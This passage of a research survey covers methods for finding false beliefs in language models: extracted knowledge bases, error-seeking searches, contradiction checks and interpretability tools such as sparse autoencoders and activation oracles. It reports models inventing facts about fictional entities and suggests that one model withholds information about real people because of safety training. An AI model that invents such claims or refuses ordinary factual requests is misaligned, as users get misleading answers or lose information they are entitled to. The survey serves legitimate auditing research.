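The average J was 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for the television series and 0.51 for the stock index. J is the number of entities two runs share divided by the number that appear in either, so a value of 0.33 means that two runs of equal size share about half their entities. When near-identical names were counted as matches, agreement for Babylon was 58%. Agreement was 72% for the most popular entities and 49% for those missing from Wikidata.

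Starting from a different entity made almost no difference, which supports Hu and colleagues' view that the choice of Vannevar Bush as the starting point was unimportant. Changing the language had a large effect. The Turkish run produced 412 entities about Babylon, while the Italian run had produced 11,759 when the researchers stopped it after 96 hours. The Italian run kept generating variations, such as "government of Elam" and then "government of Elam during the Babylonian period".

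The choice of model mattered too. Three of the five other models hadn't finished after 96 hours. Llama 4 Scout had produced 2.5 million triples about ancient Babylon, most of them made up or off topic, compared with about 12,000 from GPT-4.1-mini. One of Llama's entities was the Central Bank of Iraq, founded in 1947. Nobody has run the method to completion without restricting it to a topic, so even the largest database is incomplete.

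Giordano and Razniewski recommend combining runs. Agreement on entities rose from 58% to 75% when they kept only what three runs had in common and compared the results with those from other sets of three. An auditor looking for false beliefs could do the same, because a false triple that appears in most runs is less likely to be a guess. But every run uses the same prompt, so the triple would show only the kind of repetition that defines a self-consistent error. Giordano and Razniewski also didn't check whether any of the triples were true.

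### Guesses that look like facts

A language model asked to list all its knowledge may keep producing claims after that knowledge runs out. This may have happened in the first GPTKB, where 860,000 entities had exactly 10 triples, 66,000 had exactly 50, and most of the others had close to one of those numbers. Both numbers appear in the prompt, so the counts probably reflect the prompt more than the extent of GPT-4o-mini's knowledge about each entity.

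Giordano and Razniewski (2026) tested this more directly in *Beyond Questions*. They made up 100 entities, including the Valdora Strait, an underground railway in Dresden and a flying public transport system in Milan, and used the GPTKB prompt to ask three models about them. The right response was an empty list. GPT-5.4 listed 213 triples about 22 of the entities, DeepSeek V3.2 listed 1,944 about 43, and Llama 4 Scout listed 617 about 91. No one had written about these entities, so the models can hardly have learned false beliefs about them. The triples were almost certainly guesses, but in a database they would look the same as any others.

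The number of guesses also depends on how many facts the prompt requests. The same study checked triples about real entities against Wikipedia and other web pages. Asking DeepSeek V3.2 for more facts per entity cut the share supported by those sources from 56% to between 31% and 36%. For GPT-5.4, it fell from 66% to between 52% and 55%, while the share of the sources' facts that the model mentioned rose from 21% to 27%. When Claude Opus 4.6 was allowed to reason for longer, its lists grew from an average of 11 triples to 23, and the supported share fell from 71% to 54%. Unsupported triples aren't necessarily false, but the pattern suggests that models add less reliable claims when they list more facts.

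The database can also miss beliefs the model holds. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 real people, compared with at most 16 of 100 entities in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training has made it less likely to give information about individuals. Any false beliefs it holds about those 32 people would be missing from the database.

All this makes it hard to treat a database as K, the set of claims that a model treats as true. One prompt produces a longer but less accurate list than another, and neither list is a definitive record of what the model believes. The published checks measure what share of the triples is true, but not whether the model consistently treats the false ones as true. An auditor could test this by taking the false triples from a sample, asking about each in several other wordings, and checking whether the model relies on them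 in other tasks. This would take little work for a few hundred triples, and it would give the first estimate of how many of the errors are false beliefs.

### What triples leave out

The GPTKB prompt includes an instruction to return an empty list if the subject isn't a named entity. This excludes many ordinary beliefs, such as the superstition in TruthfulQA about smashing a mirror, since a mirror isn't a named entity. It also excludes most claims about diseases, foods or materials in general.

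A triple also has room for only two things and one relation between them. GPT-5.1 sometimes worked around this limit by putting part of the fact into the relation, as in (Chemnitz, distanceToDresden, 75km). But many beliefs depend on conditions that don't fit in a triple. For example, a model might believe that one drug is dangerous only in combination with another and above a certain dose.

Rules and procedures are harder to write out and check. Even a complete check of a model's factual beliefs would miss its mistakes about grammar, such as a faulty rule for verb agreement or the non-existent constructions that Dunn and Eida looked for.

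## Can an automated search go straight to the errors?

An auditor who checks random entries in a database like GPTKB 2.0 may have to read about 50 to find a false one. To find errors faster, an automated search uses the ones it has already found to choose its next questions. Each question costs money, so the aim is to find as many errors as possible within a fixed budget. This approach works best when errors resemble one another. Most such searches can find only errors that some reference text contradicts. Contradiction checks don't need a reference text, but they show only that the model is wrong somewhere.

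### Looking for confident mistakes

The idea is older than today's language models. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. In their example, a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats may learn to go by colour alone, and then confidently label a white dog as a cat. The researchers call such a confident error an unknown unknown, because the classifier's confidence gives no warning of it.

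Their method first groups inputs that have similar features and that the classifier labelled with similar confidence. It then repeatedly picks a group, draws an input from it and asks a person for the correct label. After drawing once from every group, it picks the group i with the highest value of

(errors found in group i) / nᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of queries in that group so far and n is the number in all groups. (This leaves out the cost of each query and a correction for groups that are running low.) The first term favours groups that have produced errors, and the second favours groups that the search has hardly explored. Suppose 20 queries in group A found eight errors and two queries in group B found none. A scores 0.40 + 0.56 = 0.96 and B scores 1.76, so the next query goes to B. If B keeps producing nothing, the search returns to A after five more queries.

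In a test on photographs, the method spent few queries on white cats, which were in the classifier's training data, and more on white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which weren't. The method did better than random sampling. But Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that errors cluster and that the available features can describe the clusters. Without useful features, they write, no algorithm would do better than a blind search.

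Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, objected to counting every confident error as a discovery. Earlier searches typically counted errors made with a confidence above 0.65, but a classifier that is 65% confident should be wrong 35% of the time. Maurer and Bennette therefore divide the number of errors found by the number to expect from the classifier's own confidence:

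errors found / Σ(1 − cₓ)

Here cₓ is the confidence for each queried input x. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and 30 are wrong, the ratio is 30/10 = 3, so the model is badly overconfident. They also report Bansal and Weld's objection that a search rewarded equally for every error will tend to collect near-duplicates.

### Stochastic error ascent

In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to language models and called it stochastic error ascent. It needs only a model's answers, so it works on commercial models. Its reference text is English Wikipedia, split into 7.1 million documents and 28.8 million paragraphs. GPT-4o reads a paragraph, writes four-option multiple-choice questions about it, and then rewords them, for a total of 25 questions per paragraph.

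The objective is to choose the set of paragraphs S that maximises

T(S) = (wrong answers to questions about S) / (all questions about S)

while keeping the total cost below a budget C. Nobody could afford to try every possible set, so the program builds S in steps:

1. It takes 40 paragraphs from 13 Wikipedia categories and asks the model 25 questions about each.
2. If the model gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, the paragraph becomes a "source error". The program removes it from the pool so that the search can't go round in a loop.
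3. The program retrieves text that resembles the source errors. It compares embeddings by cosine similarity, a·b/(|a||b|), first with the abstracts of documents and then with the paragraphs inside the best matches. It keeps the 50 most similar paragraphs for each source error and picks 40 at random from the combined results.
4. It asks about the new paragraphs and adds links to a graph, from each source error to the similar error-causing paragraphs that came next. Everything reachable from a paragraph along these links is its descendants, and the average error rate of its descendants is its cumulative error.
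5. It drops any source error whose cumulative error is below 0.5, so that unproductive leads stop guiding the search.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until the cost reaches C.

The program stops when the money runs out, even if there are more errors to find. In the main experiments it ran for 20 steps, or 800 paragraphs and 20,000 questions for each model.

It is unclear which paragraphs the pruning rule counts as descendants. If it counts only those with error rates above 0.5, their average can't fall below 0.5, so the example below counts every paragraph that the program retrieved from a source error.

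### A short search

Suppose an auditor can ask 225 questions, enough for three steps of three paragraphs each. The three named artists come from Song and colleagues' list of GPT-4o's errors, but the other paragraphs, the links and the counts are invented.

| Step | Paragraph | Retrieved from | Wrong answers out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paa Joe's exhibitions | starting set | 15 |
| 1 | A baseball coach's career | starting set | 13 |
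| 1 | A river | starting set | 2 |
| 2 | Mimi Cherono Ng'ok's exhibitions | Paa Joe | 17 |
| 2 | A second coach's career | first coach | 8 |
| 2 | A third coach's career | first coach | 6 |
| 3 | Clare Kenny's exhibitions | Ng'ok | 14 |
| 3 | Another artist's exhibitions | Paa Joe | 18 |
| 3 | The history of a gallery | Ng'ok | 9 |

After the first step, Paa Joe and the first coach are source errors because the model got more than half of their questions wrong. The second step follows up on both. The coach's cumulative error is (8 + 6)/50 = 0.28, so the program drops him. Paa Joe's is 17/25 = 0.68, so he stays, and Ng'ok becomes a new source error. The third step looks only for text like these two artists' exhibition lists, and it uses up the budget. The share of wrong answers rises from 40% in the first step to 55% in the third.

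GPT-4o's real mistakes on these subjects were specific and fluent. For example, it placed a series by Ng'ok in the 2019 Whitney Biennial and added a paragraph on how well her work suited the Biennial's themes. The answer in the answer key was African Photography Encounters.

### What the search found

Song and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and compared their search with Automated Capability Discovery, in which a language model invents test tasks from its own knowledge. On the same budget, their search found 40.7 times as many errors, at 1/599 of the cost per error. These ratios are hard to interpret because the researchers counted paragraphs that caused errors for their own method and failed tasks for the other.

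The comparison with AutoBencher, which builds difficult benchmarks from Wikipedia pages on chosen topics, is fairer. With equal numbers of questions, the models got an average of 38% wrong in the new search and 30% wrong in AutoBencher's. Song and colleagues report this as a 26.7% improvement, and each error cost a ninth as much to find. When they replaced the retrieved paragraphs with random ones, the error rate hardly rose from step to step, which is good evidence that following similar errors helps.

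A full search run of 20,000 questions cost about $29 to $77, depending on the model. If about 40% of the answers were wrong, each wrong answer cost a cent or less, though many of these answered the same question in different words.

However, perhaps few of these errors are false beliefs. A model that knows nothing about an obscure exhibition and guesses among four options will be wrong 75% of the time, which is enough for the paragraph to count as a source error. An auditor could separate many guesses from beliefs by checking whether the model picks the same wrong option each time. If it guessed at random on five wordings of a question, the chance of it picking the same wrong option every time would be 3 × (1/4)⁵, or about 0.3%. The auditor would also have to shuffle the options, in case the model tends to pick the first one.

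One experiment suggests that some of the errors are more persistent than guesses would be. Song and colleagues took 1,000 questions that GPT-4o had got wrong and asked them again with the relevant facts in the prompt. It got only 28.6% right, which they attribute to the model relying on its memory over the text. But random choice would get about 25%, so faulty questions or answer keys might also explain the result, though five students who checked 1,000 of the generated questions against their source paragraphs found no faults.

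The researchers also mapped the source errors by similarity. Errors by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini overlapped in one cluster, which was mostly about culture and the arts. Errors by Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs were in another cluster, mainly about health, fitness and the natural sciences. A language model that summarised the two clusters listed difficulty with dates and the order of events for both. When the search began from random paragraphs instead of the 13 categories, the errors were largely about sport, music, transport projects and places in Russia.

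These clusters are weak evidence of where a model's errors are concentrated. A program that keeps retrieving text similar to its earlier finds would produce clusters even if the errors were spread evenly. To show that GPT-4o is especially bad at art, an auditor would have to compare its error rate on random paragraphs about art with its error rate on random paragraphs about other subjects.

### What a search misses

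A stable false belief about one person's birthday may have only correct beliefs around it, so there would be no similar errors nearby to guide the search. The search would have to find it by chance, and checking 800 of 28.8 million paragraphs covers only one in 36,000.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, tried to reduce this problem by dividing the budget between new topics and variations on questions the model had already failed. Their program chooses where to look with a formula much like the one above. Across 12 models and five starting benchmarks, the models got between 31% and 90% of the generated questions wrong, and each test case cost less than $0.10 on average. When the researchers clustered the failures, between 32% and 51% fell outside every cluster for the five models whose figures they report. The share depends on the clustering method, but it suggests that isolated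 errors are common even when much of the search is near known ones.

Errors are also hard to predict from the text alone. Song and colleagues trained two small classifiers on paragraphs from their search to predict whether GPT-4o would fail on them. The classifiers were right only 66% and 68% of the time.

A larger limitation is that both programs test models against answers already on record. Stochastic error ascent is still a confirmatory test that uses Wikipedia instead of a benchmark, so it misses any false belief that doesn't lead to a wrong answer about something in Wikipedia.

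### Answers that can't all be true

A contradiction check looks for conflicts like the mismatched spouses in GPTKB, but does so by asking logically linked questions. It needs no answer key. Using statements from *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026), the auditor could ask:

1. Is Paris in France?
2. Is France in Europe?
3. Is Paris in a European country?

If the model answers yes, yes and no, at least one answer must be wrong, because the first two imply that the third should be yes. The contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong, since changing any one of the three would remove it. Most people already know that the third is the mistake, but if the questions were about a village, district and province unknown to the auditor, the auditor couldn't tell which answer to correct.

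Many errors would also pass. Of the eight possible sets of answers to the three questions, seven contain a mistake, but only yes-yes-no is contradictory. A model that answered no, yes and no would be wrong twice but consistent. A model could even believe, without contradiction, that Paris is in Japan, Japan is in Asia and Paris is in an Asian country. Adding linked questions would catch more mistakes, but it could not catch a set of false beliefs that are all consistent with each other.

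Programs can write linked questions in bulk. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes Drowzee, a system that takes triples from a knowledge base and applies rules such as negation, symmetry and transitivity to generate questions. Drowzee compares the model's answers with known facts. An auditor could instead compare the answers only with each other, and could take the triples from a database the model itself had written out.

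Some contradictions are easy to find. According to *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), Llama-2 70B answered yes when asked if an albatross is an organism, and also when asked if it is not one. The same survey describes BeliefBank, a 2021 system that finds and flips answers that clash with many others. This could repair an isolated mistake, but if most of the linked answers were false, it might flip a true one.

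Automated searches also raise false alarms. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports mixed results from about 560,000 tests of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The tests used 36 rules, such as that rewording an input shouldn't change the output. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) concludes that some false alarms are unavoidable. For example, a rewording may change the meaning slightly, so that two different answers are both correct.

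Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measured how well contradictions predict errors in seven recent models. In one case, the prompt contains reports about whether a textile plant will close, along with the past accuracy of each source. The model has to estimate, in separate conversations, the probability that the plant will close, the probability that a certain newspaper is careful, and the probability of closure if the newspaper is careful or careless. The correct answers fit together:

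0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

The left side combines the two possibilities about the newspaper, and the right side is the overall probability of closure. If a model gave the four numbers on the left but answered 0.45 when asked directly, it would contradict itself. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), 0.45 and 0.307 differ by 0.61. Whatever the true probability is, the errors of the direct and combined estimates must add up to at least 0.61, so at least one of them is off by 0.3 or more.

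In all seven models, larger gaps between the direct answer and the combined estimate went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is expected, because the direct answer is used to calculate both the gap and the error. Which of the two was more accurate depended on the model. When the gap was above 0.5, the combined estimate was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5. In four of the models, Potash found contradictions that persisted when he reworded the questions.

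Consistent answers weren't always accurate. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most consistent model, had a gap of 0.1 or less in 94 of 130 cases. But its direct answers in those cases were off by 0.25 on average, or about six percentage points for a probability near 50%. Some of that error comes from prompts that used words such as "usually" instead of numbers. Potash tested judgements about information in the prompt, so the correlations may not hold for stored facts.

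An auditor should also record how often a model declines to answer. In *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B had a contradiction score of 0.025 but committed to an answer in only 7.4% of cases. Another small model had a score of 0.166 and committed in 30.9%. Weak models are poor at spotting contradictions. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models 380 sets of contradictory statements about the positions of objects. GPT-4o noticed the contradiction in 15% of them and o4-mini in 99%. Where the questions allow it, a program that applies fixed logical rules would be a safer way to find contradictions than a model.

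### Language models as auditors

An auditor could instead have a language model run the whole search. That model would form a theory about where another model goes wrong, write questions to test the theory and revise it. But language models, like people, tend to choose tests that seem likely to confirm their theory.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and let them work out the rule by proposing other triples. Someone who guesses "add two each time" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" both times. But the rule was any three increasing numbers, so a "yes" to 1, 2, 3 would have shown that the guess was wrong.

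The researchers gave similar puzzles to eleven models, counting three Qwen models twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Every model proposed more triples that fitted its current guess than triples that contradicted it, with between 0.14 and 0.72 contradictory triples for each fitting one. To encourage disproof, the researchers then tried two instructions, one to reverse some property of the model's last triple and one to look for two opposite rules at once.

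Jhaveri and colleagues report that such instructions raised the average share of rules discovered from 42% to 56%, but those figures match only the six models that used step-by-step reasoning. Across all eleven models, the average rose from about 32% to 39%, and the effects on the other five were small and mixed. None of the models is from the newest generation, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 73% of the rules without help.

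Testing for confirmation can still disprove a guess that is broader than the truth. An auditing model that suspects errors about all art exhibitions can discover that it is wrong by asking about more exhibitions. But if the audited model is just as unreliable about concerts and festivals, the auditor will discover this only by asking about something other than exhibitions. Stochastic error ascent has the same weakness, because after the first step it looks only for text that resembles earlier errors. Huang and colleagues' program partly corrects for this. Before describing a pattern of failure, it compares failures at the edge of a cluster with the most similar questions that the model got right.

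## Can a mistaken belief be found inside a model without a hypothesis about it?

Every search described so far requires a person or program to ask a question that the model would answer wrongly because of its false belief. Other methods don't need such a question. Some reconstruct how the model represents a whole domain and compare that with the facts, some sort its activations into recurring features, and some train another model to describe the activations in words. These methods have produced surprising findings, but in the best-known cases of errors that models learned on their own, users noticed the mistake first and researchers then used the tools to explain it.

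### A map of Manhattan learned from directions

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, only on directions for trips through Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps whose distances they had randomly altered, and a third from routes that wandered at random.

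All three models seemed to have learned the city's layout. Given a new start and destination, they produced a valid route 96% to 99% of the time, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one in 97% of cases. The next turn to which each model gave the highest probability was legal almost every time. A linear probe identified the current intersection from their activations with 91% to 99% accuracy.

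### Two tests on a street with four junctions

A legal next turn is weak evidence that a model is tracking its location correctly, because different places often allow the same turns. Imagine a town with a single street and four junctions, P, Q, R and S, from west to east. A car can go east or west from both Q and R, so a model that mixed them up would still output a legal turn at either one. The mistake shows up only over two moves, because "east, east" takes a car from Q to S but takes a car at R off the end of the street.

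Vafa and colleagues designed the distinction test to find differences like this. From P, the route "east" leads to Q and "east, east" leads to R. The model should then accept "east, east" as the next moves for the car at Q and reject them for the car at R. Distinction recall is the share of the real differences between two places that the model reproduces. Distinction precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

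The compression test compares two routes to the same place. From P, "east" and "east, east, west" both end at Q, so the same continuations should be possible after both. A pair of routes scores 1 if the model allows the same continuations after both and 0 if it doesn't. In both tests, a model counts as allowing a continuation if it gives each turn in it a probability above 1%.

| Routes used for training | Next turn legal | Probe finds location | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
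|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered distances | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random wandering | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on shortest routes treated two routes to the same place alike only 10% of the time. The model trained on random wandering told different places apart almost perfectly, but it still treated two routes to the same place differently about half the time.

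Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in language models of the time, using puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings open, it scored only 0.21 on compression.

### Streets that don't exist

To see what the errors looked like, the researchers drew the map that each model's routes implied. They kept the intersections in their real positions and had a program trace the routes the model wrote for 6,400 pairs of start and destination. The program added a false street only when it couldn't otherwise draw a route. For the model trained on random wandering, the map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others.

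When the researchers took correct routes and mislabelled turns at random, as often as the model made errors, the program drew a map much closer to the real one than the map it drew from the model's routes, so the model's errors must have had some pattern. But a false street on the map isn't necessarily a false belief in the model, because the program added the street to fit a route, and a different program might have added a different street. An auditor would need to check whether the model relies on the same false street on many trips to different destinations.

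The researchers also forced the models to take detours by replacing some of their turns with random legal ones. The model trained on shortest routes completed 69% of its trips with 1% of turns replaced, 8% with 10% replaced, and none with half replaced. The model trained on random wandering completed 97% of its trips with half replaced and 74% with three-quarters replaced.

Vafa and colleagues attribute these failures to incoherent maps. The model with the better test scores handled detours better, which supports their explanation. But the impossible streets described above came from that same model, so a strange reconstructed map doesn't necessarily mean that a model will fail on detours. The model trained on shortest routes may have failed mainly because its training data included no cars leaving the shortest route.

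*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reused the Manhattan data but changed the test trips so that they didn't require longer planning than the training trips, which made failures more likely to reflect errors in the model's map. It also used a 48-layer network about the same size as the original 12-layer one and found that extra depth improved results substantially, so some of the incoherence may come from the earlier network's design. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) still uses the benchmark to look for errors that tests of the next turn miss.

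With this approach, an auditor doesn't have to guess which street the model has wrong, but does need the complete, correct map. The two tests also work only in domains with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as street networks and board games.

### Planets without a law of gravity

In a follow-up, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that predicts orbits has learned the law behind them. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the planets' positions were nearly perfect (an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

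F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Finally, they ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, and none resembled Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). The program found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

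This is better evidence that the model lacked a law than that it believed a false one. A program that searches for formulas will return something even when there is no simple rule to find, and a model with a stable false law should have produced roughly the same wrong formula each time. A light planet's path around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's mass, so the orbits also gave the model little chance to learn that mass, which the force formula requires. But this can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas also leave out distance, which the model could have worked out from the positions.

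The study found a more systematic mistake in models trained on the board game Othello. When the researchers trained a model further to write out the board after a series of moves, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still got the set of legal next moves right. In another test, models treated two different boards more alike if both allowed the same moves. This is the confusion between junctions Q and R on a larger scale. It is the closest either study comes to finding a false rule that a model has learned, namely that positions with the same legal moves are the same position. But the researchers already had a hypothesis about this confusion, because training rewards a model only for predicting the next move.

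### Sorting activations without labels

Nobody has fully mapped most of what a language model has learned, so other researchers start from the activations and look for recurring patterns.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to take a list of activations apart and put it back together. Call the list x. The network converts x into a list of features, z, which is usually longer than x but consists almost entirely of zeros. It then tries to rebuild x from z. In a common version,

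z = ReLU(TopK(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂))

x̂ = W₂z + b₃

where x̂ is the rebuilt list, W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ are learned constants. TopK keeps the K largest numbers and sets the others to zero, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make |x − x̂|² as small as possible.

Suppose x has only two numbers, and the network has three features for the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If x is (3, 4), the network could rebuild it from the first two features. But if only one feature can be active (K = 1), it would have to use the third at a strength of 5, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Limiting the number of active features pushes the network to find directions that often occur in the data, without anyone specifying them.

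To find out what a feature responds to, researchers usually show a language model some texts that strongly activate the feature and others that don't, and ask it what the first group has in common. They test the resulting label by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other texts. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, this test can't distinguish a label that describes what the feature does from one that describes something merely correlated with it.

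Sparse autoencoders became less popular after they did badly in large comparisons. In one, researchers trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. Those that used a sparse autoencoder's features did no better than those that used the model's activations directly. In another, asking a model to mention a concept worked better than amplifying the matching feature.

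Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that these comparisons tested the wrong skill. In each task, the researcher already knew the concept and wanted to detect it or act on it. A sparse autoencoder is at a disadvantage there, because rebuilding the activations loses some information. It is more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. For example, researchers have used features to find out what makes people click on headlines. Others found that a Claude model writing a couplet represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it began the second line.

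The argument is convincing for the cases that Peng and colleagues discuss, but most of those cases had data on the outcome to be predicted, which an audit for unknown false beliefs lacks. The headline researchers chose, from thousands of features, the ones that predicted clicks. To choose features that predict false beliefs, an auditor would already need a set of known false beliefs. The auditor could instead look for features that are common in answers that contradict each other, since finding contradictions doesn't require an answer key. The auditor would then have to test any pattern on new answers to avoid circular analysis. Peng and colleagues note that once a concept is put into words, researchers can label texts for it directly and stop relying on the feature.

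### A topic is not a claim

Even a well-labelled feature seldom reveals what a model believes. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists one labelled "Biblical verses or religious references". The feature is active on 0.030% of tokens and makes words such as "verse" and "scripture" more likely. An auditor can tell from this that the model recognises the Bible, but not whether it believes a particular verse is in Genesis or Exodus.

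Features record which things are present, but a claim also depends on how those things are related. "Vienna is east of Prague" and "Prague is east of Vienna" would probably activate many of the same features, although only the first is true. Similarly, Peng and colleagues list a "Byzantine Empire" feature that responds to English, French and Spanish passages about the empire, and it would presumably respond to false passages too.

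Some feature labels look like claims, such as "Everything's bigger in Texas" in Peng and colleagues' examples. But that feature may only detect people repeating the saying, and a model can recognise a saying without believing it. To find out whether the model believes it, an auditor would have to question the model about Texas. The feature would then have suggested what to ask, which is still useful if the auditor has run out of ideas.

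### Asking about activations in plain language

Sentences can express relations that a list of features can't, so some researchers train a language model to read activations and write about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to examine. They give the copy a question with placeholder tokens in it and add the original model's activations at those positions:

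h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

Here v is the list of activations being examined, h is the copy's own list at the placeholder, and |·| is the length of a list treated as a vector. The formula scales v to the same length as h, so that activations from different sources have a similar influence. The researchers trained the copy on about a million examples, including questions about a chatbot's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and tasks of predicting the words before or after the activations.

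In one test, the researchers taught models facts about 100 fictional people, such as each person's favourite food, sport and drink, then took the activations from a prompt that contained only the person's name. When asked about an attribute, the oracle was right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly, so an auditor would have learned far more by asking the models directly. However, the models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so they may not have stored the facts firmly.

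Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrongly and don't signal when they are unsure. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training in several ways, which raised a score for not inventing details from 68.8% to 84.6%. They also asked each question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. On a task where the oracle had to name a secret word, this filter raised the share of answers that were right from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the questions with an answer. Out of 1,000 questions, it would keep about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, and discard about 283 right ones.

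As with the model's own answers, repeated sampling can't remove a mistake that the oracle makes every time. Because the oracle is a copy of the audited model, it starts with the same false beliefs. Bauer and colleagues warn that an oracle can reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that text alone. If someone asked it whether Adam Kalai was born on 15 June, it might reconstruct his name and then answer from its own false belief about his birthday. The answer would match the audited model's belief even though the oracle hadn't read that belief from the activations.

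An oracle also needs a question, which brings back the problem of knowing what to ask.

### Descriptions that nobody asked for

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. Their system, developed at Anthropic, has two parts, both made from copies of the audited model. A verbalizer turns a list of activations h into a few short paragraphs of English. A reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt list, ĥ, is close to h. The researchers measure success as

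variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − m|²)

where m is the average of all the activations. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The researchers first trained both parts on summaries of the text that led up to each activation, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8. A good part of the variation is therefore still missing from the descriptions, and a false belief could be in that part.

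The descriptions often contain invented details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer might name a king the text doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions usually get the theme right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several neighbouring tokens. They read the descriptions for recurring themes.

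Natural language autoencoders are poor at distinguishing true details from false ones, which is a serious limitation for this kind of audit because false beliefs are often about details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on activations from 40 conversations. When the true account of an activation competed with accounts of other activations, it won all 320 comparisons. When it competed with fluent accounts of the same activation that contained one, two or four false claims, it won only 56% to 64%, compared with 50% for chance. The paper attributes this to training, which rewards whatever separates one activation from another. If a text is about a dynasty, mentioning the dynasty helps to separate it from a recipe, but naming the right king may add very little.

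In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) replaced the single rebuilt list with a model of all the activations that would fit a description. This change slowed the growth of invented claims during training in three families of open models.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used another model to judge the descriptions, rewarding true claims about the text and penalising false ones. A short period of this training made the descriptions more accurate, but a long one made them vague. An auditor using this approach would have to define "false" carefully, because a judge that penalised every claim that is false about the world would also penalise an accurate description of a false belief.

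Bazzani and Mossing also found evidence that descriptions can bring out latent knowledge. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to identify a blogger's age group, a book's era and an essay writer's native language, wording each question in 32 ways. For almost every wording, the model did better when it read descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 could answer far more accurately from the text alone, so descriptions would help a model like that less.

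Another of their tests measured whether a judge could tell from the descriptions if a model believed its wrong answer or had gone along with a misleading hint. This is closer to an auditor's problem. Performance improved early in training and then plateaued, whatever the researchers changed. They suspect that the activations contain little information about what the model would have answered without the hint. If so, the auditor would do better to remove the hint and ask again.

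### Two mistakes that users noticed first

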